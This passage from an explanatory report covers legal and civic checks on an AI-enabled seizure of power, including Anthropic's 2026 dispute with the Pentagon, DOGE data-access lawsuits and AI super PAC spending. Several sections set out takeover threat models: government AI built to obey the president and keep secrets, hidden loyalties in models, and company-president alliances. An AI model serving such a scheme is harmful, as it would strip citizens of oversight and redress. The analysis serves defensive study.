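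A group that establishes standing then needs evidence from the government, which may refuse to disclose it on grounds of secrecy. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, established standing to challenge the interception of internet traffic, again with the ACLU's help. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

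Courts do not always accept the government's reasons for secrecy. The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights are suing for a secret memo that reportedly declares US missile strikes on boats lawful and promises the people involved immunity from prosecution. In October 2026 a judge rejected several of the government's reasons for withholding the memo and ordered officials to hand it over for private review. Memos like this could also help a power grab, because soldiers who would otherwise refuse an unlawful order may obey it if government lawyers have approved it.

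If a civil-liberties group's client wins, the judge usually issues an order, which someone has to enforce. Judges can punish officials for contempt, but the marshals who would carry out the punishment work for the Justice Department. AI agents could also do damage before a judge learns of it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic sued the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The case reached a final ruling less than six months after the complaint. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account.

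American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The company had top-secret clearance and, from July 2025, an agreement with the defence department worth up to $200 million. Its terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to block a forbidden use.

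In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a "supply-chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the department was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential to it in the second.

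Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on March 3. The government's only written justification for it was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who called Anthropic hostile. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

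Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to file in two courts because the department had used two statutes, and challenges under one of them must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

On March 26 Lin suspended all the measures at issue in the California case, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed financial harm to a single company against the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. This reasoning is worrying for anyone who counts on courts to stop a power grab, because a leader might well act during a war or a declared emergency, when judges are most reluctant to step in.

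### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. A month later the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's opinion at length.

| | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A procurement law for national-security systems that dates from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
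| Who counts as a risk | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Advance warning | The department owed Anthropic a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

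Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. In court, the company presented evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government had no contrary evidence. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin found no concrete reason to believe that it would.

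The two judges in the D.C. Circuit majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, took the danger more seriously. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. They assumed the company's intentions were good, but thought intentions were irrelevant under the 2018 law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion, and that a contractor openly enforcing its own terms was not engaged in it. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

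The two readings of the law can both be right because the definitions differ. The disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile, and each side has some evidence. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling" in his announcement, and Michael complained in his memo about the company's behaviour in the press. But Amodei had spoken publicly about AI safety for years, and the government acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

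For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Lin's ruling also remained in effect, so the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business are not in force. The government has said it will appeal that ruling, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

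Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the September ruling may well not be final.

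### What the groups argued

Most of the organizations that filed amicus briefs supported Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit received fifteen briefs on the company's side on April 22 alone. They came from former military leaders, technology trade associations, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google, among others. One was from 149 former judges and Democracy Defenders Fund, a rule-of-law group.

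Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, wrote the only brief for the government on that court's docket. In a later statement, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty the military faces when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful uses of it.

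*Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) summarizes the briefs in the California case. EFF filed jointly with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. On speech, they argued that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for disagreeing with it. They went further and argued that Anthropic's choices about what Claude produces are expression, so forcing the company to change Claude's output is like forcing a person to say something they do not believe.

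In the D.C. Circuit, the ACLU and CDT also argued that the government was punishing protected advocacy. They spent much of their brief on why that advocacy mattered, describing what AI could reveal when agencies apply it to huge collections of personal data and how little existing privacy law does to prevent that.

The international digital-rights group Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights, the Abolitionist Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project supported neither side, because they considered the collaboration between Anthropic and the Pentagon unlawful in itself. They argued that the military's use of Claude leaves people too little time to check whether a target is lawful. They accused both parties of jointly committing war crimes, including in US strikes on Iran.

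These arguments would have different effects in an AI-enabled power grab. The free-speech argument protects a company's choices whatever they are, so it would also protect a company that wanted its model to serve the president without question. The surveillance argument gives legislators a reason to limit the government directly. Only the argument from Access Now and its partners would still work if a company cooperated willingly.

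The briefs' influence on the result is difficult to judge. In the First Amendment part of the ruling, Lin cited AI employees and trade associations as evidence that the government's actions were frightening other people into silence. Their briefs supplied facts about their own fields. In a similar case, a democracy organization might have more effect by finding witnesses than by repeating legal arguments the company's lawyers are already making.

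### A protection that depends on the company

The case is encouraging in some ways. FIRE, EFF and Cato filed in the D.C. Circuit only three days after Anthropic sued. They defended a limit on how the state may use AI without needing to accept any prediction about superintelligence, and none of the arguments that Lima-Strong and Hendrix summarize is about a future AI coup. The government also obeyed Lin's emergency order for more than five months.

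But Anthropic was unusually well placed to sue. It knew exactly what the government had done to it because the president had announced it on social media, it could point to billions of dollars in threatened revenue, and it could afford to fight in two courts at once. A person whom an AI system has secretly marked as a troublemaker has none of these advantages.

The company also had to be willing to fight in court. The Forethought newsletter estimates that an alliance between a company and an elected leader is one of the most likely routes to a power grab. A company in such an alliance would have no reason to sue, and outsiders might not learn what it had agreed to. Employees could expose the arrangement, but a lawsuit would still need a plaintiff with standing.

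The case was about whether the government could punish Anthropic for refusing, so even a complete victory for the company would not have stopped the Pentagon from using AI for surveillance. Lin stressed that the department may choose its own suppliers, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many others had never raised such concerns.

Hegseth complained that Anthropic was trying to seize a veto over military operations. The evidence in Lin's order does little to support this, since the company had agreed that the department makes military decisions and had offered to help it switch suppliers. But the general worry is reasonable. If the armed forces could not do without a company's AI, the company might gain real power over the state by threatening to withhold it, and its chief executive would not be accountable to voters.

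EFF shares part of this worry. Its *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomed Lin's decision but objected to letting a few powerful people decide, in private contract talks, how far the government can watch Americans. EFF wants Congress to write the limits into law, as do the ACLU and CDT. This seems right, since a company can change its policy or its owners much more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

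### Would protecting AI output block regulation?

Lin based the First Amendment ruling on Amodei's public statements. EFF noted that this left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. The question matters because the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had acted because of Anthropic's refusal, not because of anything the company said.

Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that declining to provide a service is not speech, however principled the reasons. It allows for a possible exception based on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not make a web designer create custom wedding sites with a message the designer rejected. A language model consists of expression in a sense, so Anthropic might be able to make a similar claim about custom versions of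 Claude.

If courts accepted that claim, companies could use it against safety rules. For example, if a state required every large AI model to refuse to help plan a coup, a rule that Forethought asks companies to adopt for themselves, a company could object that the state was dictating what its model says. American courts usually strike down laws that restrict speech because of its content, unless the government can show a compelling need and no less restrictive way to meet it.

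Transparency rules could also be challenged on free-speech grounds. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social-media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech, on the ground that it probably compelled speech. The AI company Character.AI has already argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output, in a lawsuit brought by a mother over the death of her teenage son. In 2025 the judge declined to treat the output as speech at that early stage of the case.

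The best reply is that a company can resist government retaliation without making the broader claim. Anthropic won in California on the narrower ground that the government had punished it for its public criticism. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in a brief that the procurement law did not cover a good-faith dispute with an American supplier, an argument that required no theory of speech. EFF and FIRE could make the same arguments without taking a position on the status of AI output.

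The narrower arguments have drawbacks, however. A company that refuses quietly would have a weaker retaliation claim than one that publicizes its refusal. The D.C. Circuit has also already rejected both the retaliation claim and the narrow reading of the 2018 law.

Even if AI output counts as speech, governments could regulate much of what matters for power grabs. The First Amendment does not protect help with a specific crime, and an armed seizure of government involves many crimes. An inspection for secret loyalties would examine whether a system hides instructions to serve someone, regardless of the opinions it expresses. Rules on such inspections and on security therefore look fairly safe from First Amendment challenges. Bans on giving the public particular answers look much less safe, and a duty to publish model specifications probably falls in between.

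Congress could avoid most of the conflict by limiting the government instead of the companies. A law could forbid federal agencies to use AI for mass surveillance, whoever built the system, and the agencies would have no free-speech rights to invoke against it. But the bill would first have to pass a Congress that V-Dem's experts already considered unlikely to investigate illegal acts by the executive, and the president, whose powers it would reduce, could veto it.

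## Rule-of-law groups and the government's own use of AI

Rule-of-law groups sue presidents and agencies that exceed their powers, and they press legislatures for tighter limits. Like other democracy organizations, they rely on officials who object to abuses and employees who disclose them. The government's use of AI could reduce the number of people who do either.

In Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a group of legal scholars expect AI to strengthen the president at the expense of Congress and the courts unless new rules prevent it. A president can direct AI across the whole executive branch, whereas members of Congress have to agree with one another before they can act. One authority can also control data centres and AI models much more easily than the skills of millions of workers.

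### Four checks that depend on people

Officials who receive an unlawful order have good reasons to refuse it. The law protects them from dismissal for refusing to break it, a later president might prosecute them for obeying, and many have moral or political objections of their own. According to Democracy Forward's *The State of Democracy in the United States* (2026), career prosecutors have resigned under political pressure, and a grand jury refused to indict six lawmakers over a video urging service members to refuse illegal orders. A president would need a change in the law to replace grand jurors, who are ordinary citizens, with AI, but could replace prosecutors more easily. The Lawfare scholars expect developers to build government AI to be obedient, ultimately to the president, unless the law requires otherwise.

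Leaks are another check on government. Insiders exposed the torture at Abu Ghraib and, in Edward Snowden's case, secret surveillance. Developers will design government AI to keep secrets, so officials may give it their most controversial tasks.

Courts can stop an unlawful programme only if they hear about it while it is still running. A government using AI could act in many places at once and finish before a judge has read the complaint. The victims would then have to seek compensation, which is hard to win from the federal government and sometimes does not make up for the harm.

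Finally, people need to know who harmed them. The scholars give the example of an AI system that hacks a rival politician without revealing that it works for the government.

Some of these problems already exist. Courts are often too slow, and governments hid their part in hacking long before AI. Losing officials who refuse orders is probably the most serious change, because those officials often become the sources of leaks or witnesses in lawsuits.

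### What a president would gain

Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who filed a brief in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, has described how AI could add to presidential power. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, lists five mechanisms:

- AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks could become so common that a state of emergency never ends, and courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies.
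- AI could let agencies punish every violation, such as every visa overstay, although many penalties are harsh because Congress expected prosecutors to save them for serious cases.
- The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, so a president could flood the country with personalized messages.
- In national security, AI whose reasoning nobody can explain would operate behind official secrecy. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination a "double black box".
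- A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo in the government against the president's wishes, and supply an opinion on matters the president has never considered.

The lecture's title refers to the last of these. Under the unitary executive theory, the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it. The Supreme Court has moved towards this view. But until now, no president could have controlled nearly three million federal employees in practice, whatever the Constitution allowed.

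Rozenshtein's early example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation Elon Musk led in early 2025. DOGE used Llama 2, an AI model from Meta, to sort federal workers' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. It later used AI to judge whether their weekly accomplishments were essential. Sorting emails is far less than governing through a model, but the government could use the same tool to look for signs of disloyalty. Meta could not have refused, because anyone can download and run Llama.

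Rozenshtein believes that today's AI, or AI only a few years away, is enough for all five mechanisms. The claim is most convincing for enforcement and staff monitoring, where agencies already hold much of the data, and less convincing for persuasion, since people may ignore the extra messages a president sends them.

None of these scholars wants to keep AI out of government or considers an executive equipped with AI a problem in itself, and some of the Lawfare group think AI should have a large role. Rozenshtein expects faster services and less bias, and suggests that automated enforcement might treat similar cases more consistently than millions of fallible officials do. A president can also fairly complain when civil servants quietly stall a lawful policy that voters chose, so rule-of-law groups would be wrong to defend every bureaucratic delay. They have a stronger case for preserving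 officials' ability to refuse unlawful orders.

### Conditions on what the government buys

An AI system that refuses unlawful orders is the nearest substitute for an official who does. Legal scholars call this "law-following AI". Congress could require it as a condition of funding, and agencies could write it into contracts. Independent testers would have to confirm that a system behaves as the supplier promised and has no secret loyalty. If this worked, every copy of the system would refuse unlawful orders, and no official would have to risk a career by refusing them.

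Someone has to tell an AI system what the law requires. Inside the executive branch, the authoritative answer usually comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose lawyers serve the president. An AI system that followed their opinions could break the law with the office's clear written approval. The Lawfare scholars ask whether the office needs reform and what reforms the Constitution would permit.

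Rozenshtein acknowledges that a president can veto limits on presidential power, interpret them narrowly, or use secrecy rules to exempt the most sensitive systems. The lecture also proposes that Congress authorize highly capable systems before agencies use them, and that emergency declarations lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. Both proposals face the same obstacles. The Brennan Center has campaigned for a similar limit on emergencies for years.

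Contract terms are weaker than a statute. An agency can drop them or change suppliers, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, and a freely downloadable model has no supplier who could object. Enforcement is also a problem because watchdog groups usually have no standing to challenge the award of a contract, although a company that loses a bid can. Congress would need to assign enforcement to somebody, such as an inspector general or its own auditors at the Government Accountability Office.

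Rule-of-law groups can draft these conditions and lobby for them, but they have no way to impose them.

### Whistleblowers, inspectors general and records requests

Organizations such as Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project advise employees who want to report wrongdoing, so they can help only when an employee has seen something. In 2026 a whistleblower at the Social Security Administration accused a former DOGE associate of planning to take data on US citizens to a new job at a government contractor. Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026) reports that judges found the allegation even more alarming than what the government had admitted. By then, lawyers had been fighting over the agency's data for about a year.

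Automation would leave fewer government employees in a position to notice wrongdoing. The engineers who install and maintain the systems may then see the most, and many of them will work for contractors. Whistleblower groups could start building contacts with these engineers now.

The Lawfare scholars also raise the possibility of government AI that automatically reports abuses to Congress. This would restore some of the oversight that leaks provide. But a president is unlikely to buy such a system unless forced to, and a mistaken report could expose a legitimate secret.

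Inspectors general are oversight officials inside agencies who have a legal right to examine records that outsiders cannot get. They could inspect an AI system's instructions and logs if they had staff who understood them. But presidents can remove inspectors general, as the mass firings of 2025 showed, or bypass them.

*AFL-CIO v. Department of Labor* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, gives an example. The Labor Department kept a database of unemployment claims, with names, Social Security numbers and bank details, in its inspector general's office under strict controls. On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed an order requiring "unfettered access" for the labor secretary and anyone the secretary chose. The department gave two DOGE affiliates access the next day.

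Democracy organizations have long supported stronger protection for these watchdogs. In 2021 Common Cause backed the Protecting Our Democracy Act, which covered whistleblowers and inspectors general (Common Dreams, 2021). The bill returned to Congress in 2025 in a version that would also speed up lawsuits to enforce congressional subpoenas (Office of Senator Schiff, *Protecting Our Democracy Act*, 2025). It would help inspectors general, but the president could veto it.

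A records request needs less cooperation, because anyone can file one under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 2026 Protect Democracy asked the Federal Communications Commission for records about a nominee's part in actions against the media, and it received documents by November. Groups have an even stronger position when a law requires regular publication. Protect Democracy's *Stopping the Consolidation of Power* describes how the White House budget office stopped publishing legally required data on its use of public money until a lawsuit forced it to restore the data. Rules that make agencies disclose how they use AI could give groups the same kind of legal claim, provided the rules are binding and cover the sensitive uses.

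Records requests fail when an agency can cite national security, when the records belong to the president's closest advisers, or when nobody outside government knows what to ask for. AI could make this better or worse. An AI system can log every instruction it receives, whereas two officials can agree on something in person and leave no record. The logs would be excellent evidence, but only if the law required agencies to keep them and somebody stopped officials from deleting them.

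### The DOGE data cases

The lawsuits over DOGE's access to federal databases are the best recent test of whether courts can act in time. They are mostly about people reading files rather than AI, but a government would need the same files for the kind of automated enforcement Rozenshtein describes.

On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered agencies to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records. Unions and other groups sued, relying mainly on the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after Watergate to stop agencies from disclosing people's records without their consent. The act has an exception for an agency's own employees who need a record to do their jobs, and it requires agencies to keep records secure. Only individuals can sue under the Privacy Act, so the unions used the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency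 decisions.

The four main cases have gone in different directions.

| Records | Who sued | Early court orders | Latest result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | Federal workers and their unions | Judge blocked DOGE's access in June 2025 | Judge found the access unlawful in October 2026; remedy undecided |
| Social Security Administration | Unions and retiree advocates | Judge restricted access in April 2025; Supreme Court suspended the order in June | Appeals court lifted the order in April 2026; case continues |
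| Treasury, Education Department and OPM | Unions and veterans | Judge blocked access in early 2025 | Appeals court lifted the order in August 2025; rehearing denied in 2026 |
| Labor Department and Department of Health and Human Services | AFL-CIO and other unions | Judge refused three requests for an emergency order | Judge found in March 2026 that the unions had standing, but key facts remain in dispute |

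The unions' clearest victory was against OPM, the government's personnel office, which holds records on tens of millions of employees, retirees and job applicants. Democracy Defenders Fund, EFF and two law firms represented the plaintiffs. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (Cote, 2026), Judge Denise Cote describes how OPM gave 17 DOGE agents and three of its own leaders sweeping access, starting on Inauguration Day. Many of the agents did not work mainly for OPM, and some were young and inexperienced. They could read and change code in systems containing personal data, while OPM's career database administrators lost their access for about two weeks.

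Cote ruled on October 20, 2026, that OPM had violated the Privacy Act by disclosing the records and by failing to protect them. The government had said that DOGE needed the data to modernize OPM's technology. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, quotes Cote's finding that the record did not support this explanation. However, the Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026) notes that the government won on a separate claim that DOGE had acted without any legal authority. The government also argues that there is nothing left to remedy, because no DOGE agent still has access and OPM found no evidence that anyone extracted the plaintiffs' data.

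The unions sued quickly, 22 days after the access began. But DOGE agents had access for five months before the injunction, much longer than someone would have needed to copy the files, and the final ruling took 21 months.

The Social Security case had worse problems than delay. MeriTalk reported that an April 2025 order limited DOGE to anonymized data, which only trained and vetted staff could access. In January 2026 the government admitted that it had given the court a wrong account. DOGE associates had used an unauthorized server, and two of them had received access to sensitive data after a court order blocked that access. A DOGE employee had signed an agreement to share data with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The Social Security Administration still did not know how much data DOGE had seen or shared.

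Three months later, the full appeals court lifted the restrictions anyway. Government Executive reports that the majority judged the order on the evidence available when the trial judge issued it in 2025, did not think the plaintiffs had shown that irreparable harm was likely, and left the new admissions for the trial court to consider. Judge Robert King, dissenting in part, wanted the court to use the corrected record and stop giving the government the benefit of the doubt. The trial judge has since opened an inquiry into whether DOGE disobeyed her orders, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

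This is a bad sign for future cases about AI. Judges relied on what the government told them when deciding whether to intervene, and the government either did not know or did not disclose what its own staff had done. An AI system could be even harder to account for, and outsiders would depend on the agency for almost all their information about it.

The courts also disagreed about when access to data harms anyone. Judge Steven Agee did not accept that "abstract access to personal information" was a concrete injury (Fortune, 2025). *Federal appeals court gives DOGE access to sensitive data at several agencies* (Sandiford, 2025) reports that appeals judges cited the Supreme Court's short emergency order in the Social Security case when they lifted the block on access to data at Treasury, Education and OPM. If a person has no claim until someone misuses the data, a court can do little to stop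 a government from assembling databases it might use in a power grab.

Even the cases the unions did not win produced information. The judge in the Labor Department case refused every request for an emergency order but let the unions question the government under the court's supervision. As a result, the court's opinion lists which DOGE affiliates received access to which systems, often with dates. The court also acknowledged that it knew little about what DOGE did at the two agencies after mid-March 2025.

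The Privacy Act may be less useful against AI than against DOGE. Judge Cote looked at the DOGE agents individually, asking who employed them, what training they had and why they needed the records. If an agency gave one properly vetted employee an AI system and told that employee to search every file for disloyalty, it could argue that it had disclosed the records only to an employee who needed them. Plaintiffs would first have to find out about the search, then challenge its purpose, perhaps as retaliation for protected speech.

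### Finding out who acted

For more than a year, 16 of the DOGE agents were identified in the OPM case by labels such as "OPM-2". The government said they were low-level employees whose names would add little, and that publishing the names could lead to harassment. Judge Cote ordered the names released in April 2026 because the public needed them to judge the government's conduct and the court's rulings. She also doubted that people with so much access were low-level.

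A similar order in a case about AI would have to cover the model version, the instructions it received and the official who approved its use. Courts can demand this information if it exists, so the outcome would depend on whether the agency kept good records. Learning the official's name is also of limited use to a victim who has no legal way to sue that official.

### State laws on suing officials

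Section 1983, a federal law, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. No equivalent law covers federal officials. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed some suits against them without a statute, but it has since narrowed that option almost to nothing. Victims can still ask for an injunction, but Protect Democracy's *The Universal Constitutional Remedies Act, explained* (2026) points out that they must show they will probably suffer the same violation again, which many cannot do.

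Protect Democracy is promoting a model state law to fill the gap by letting people sue any federal, state or local official who violates their constitutional rights. The law is based on an idea that the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar proposed in the 1980s. Allen (2026), in *Protect Democracy applauds Governor Newsom’s signing of the No Kings Act*, counts California as the fifth state to adopt such a law in 2026, after New York, Vermont, Connecticut and Massachusetts. Together these laws cover more than 70 million people. This is quick progress for a legislative campaign, and it required no action by Congress or the president.

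It is less certain whether the laws will survive in court. The model law covers officials at every level of government because states cannot legally discriminate against the federal government. Protect Democracy's *The Universal Constitutional Remedies Act changes the standards for federal law enforcement* argues that the model law is also compatible with the federal statute that shields federal employees from most lawsuits, because that statute makes an exception for violations of the Constitution. Federal officials can move a case from state court to federal court, where the judge would still apply the state law.

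The Justice Department has sued over a narrower Illinois law, which applies only to people carrying out civil immigration enforcement. *Judge: Feds can challenge IL laws teeing up lawsuits vs ICE agents* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that a judge let the challenge go ahead in August 2026. The broader laws seem less vulnerable to the discrimination argument because they treat city police officers and federal agents alike, but they remain open to the department's other argument, that a state may not regulate federal officers at all.

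### Would these laws reach harm done by AI?

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 747* (2026) makes any "natural person" acting with official authority liable for violating someone's constitutional rights or causing the violation. Neither an AI system nor the company that built it is a natural person, so a plaintiff would need to find a human being who used the system to cause the harm.

In some cases, it would be simple to show that an official who used AI caused a violation. Protect Democracy lists tax audits that target people for their political views among the abuses its model law covers. An official who told an AI system to choose the president's critics for audits would have caused the violation as surely as one who wrote the list by hand.

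A lawsuit would be harder to win if an official told the system only to find likely tax cheats, but it turned out to be selecting critics. Under Section 1983, courts hold officials responsible for their own conduct, not automatically for that of their subordinates, and they might treat an AI system like a subordinate. Many constitutional claims also require proof of an improper motive, which perhaps no person involved had. The Illinois law is narrower still, because it covers only people who "knowingly" violate the Constitution, according to Law&Crime.

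Immunity is a further obstacle. California's law gives officials the same defences they would have under Section 1983. The main one is qualified immunity, which protects an official unless the conduct violated a clearly established right. Courts usually look for earlier cases with similar facts, and there will be few for new uses of AI. Presidents have even more protection, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that nobody can sue them for damages over official acts.

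The laws could still discourage some abuses. Senior officials who have to approve an AI system might ask more questions if a court could later order them to pay damages. The threat would have little effect on officials who expected the president to stay in power and protect loyal staff.

States could close part of the gap by making officials answerable for foreseeable violations by AI systems they deploy. The Lawfare scholars raise a bolder option, a federal right to damages when the government uses AI to violate someone's rights. If Congress allowed such suits against the government itself, victims would not have to identify the responsible official, but they would still have to discover that the government had used AI against them.

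## Anti-corruption groups and the ties between AI companies and governments

Lawsuits against officials usually come after the harm, but anti-corruption groups look for problems earlier, in the dealings between officials and people who want something from them. Transparency International, which is based in Berlin and has chapters in about 100 countries, defines corruption as the abuse of entrusted power for private gain, a definition that covers a good deal of legal conduct.

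Corruption matters here because a president and an AI company can each supply what the other lacks, and the Forethought newsletter estimates that an alliance between them is one of the most likely routes to a power grab. The president can offer contracts, permits, government investment and protection from regulators. The company can offer campaign money, staff, early access to its best systems, or a version of those systems that puts the president's wishes ahead of the law. Neither side has to intend a power grab at the start. As the favours add up, both find it harder to refuse the next request.

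Most ties between governments and AI companies are ordinary business. Anthropic refused the defence secretary's demands while it was a Pentagon supplier. A large contract is therefore weak evidence of an alliance, and a watchdog that treated every contract as suspect would soon lose credibility.

### From public records to a complaint

A watchdog usually starts with records that are public by law or that it can request. It works out whose interests the people and groups named in them represent, publishes what it finds, complains to the agency that enforces the rule, and presses that agency to act. A complaint about AI money in the 2026 elections involved most of these steps.

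Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that wants light regulation of AI. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates, but it must report its donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that monitors campaign finance, noticed that two of the network's super PACs were each paying almost all their money to a single firm. Its paper *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* reports that Think Big had paid 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants, and that American Mission had paid 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group.

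Company records added to the suspicion. Both firms were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on advertising, and both gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center inferred that the firms were passing the money to established vendors who wanted to stay anonymous. It argues that federal law requires a committee to name such vendors, and filed a complaint on May 5, 2026.

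The FEC could not act on it because the commission needs four members to approve enforcement and has had only two, as Greenwood (2026) explains in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. For more than a year and a half, it has been unable even to hold a meeting. Its backlog exceeds 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year time limit. By late October, Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept.

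On December 1 a Senate committee approved two Republican nominees who would bring the FEC back to four members. Enforcement takes four votes, so any one commissioner could then block a case. A working commission may also decline to act. In 2022 the Campaign Legal Center sued the FEC for dismissing a similar complaint about hidden vendors in Donald Trump's 2020 campaign.

### Election spending by the AI industry

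*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The figure comes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White and covers two rival networks. One, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its largest donors. The other, Public First, favours stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

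The biggest contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million for all the primaries.

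The networks were much more cautious after that. Sledge compared FEC records with independent ratings of how close each race was for The Intercept, and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The largest sum spent on such a race was the $4.8 million that Leading the Future's affiliates spent to support a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

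This money could matter for a power grab if it made members of Congress afraid to investigate an AI company. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that the cryptocurrency industry's influence in Congress depends largely on such fear, and that losses in competitive races have reduced it. The same may be true of AI companies. The 2026 results suggest that voters can still punish a candidate for having unpopular backers, but they do not show what the money bought from the winners, most of whom held safe seats.

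A single donation may be more informative about a possible alliance than the $79 million. Common Dreams reports that Brockman and his wife were the largest donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump. So the president of a company that sells AI to the government gave money to Trump's own political operation. The donation was legal, and the public knows about it because the super PAC had to report it.

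### A quarter of Washington's lobbyists

Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group that also campaigns against corporate influence, has counted the lobbyists who work on AI. For *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), the group searched lobbying reports filed with the House of Representatives from 2020 through 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. About 90% of the lobbyists it found in 2025 had mentioned AI by name.

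| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
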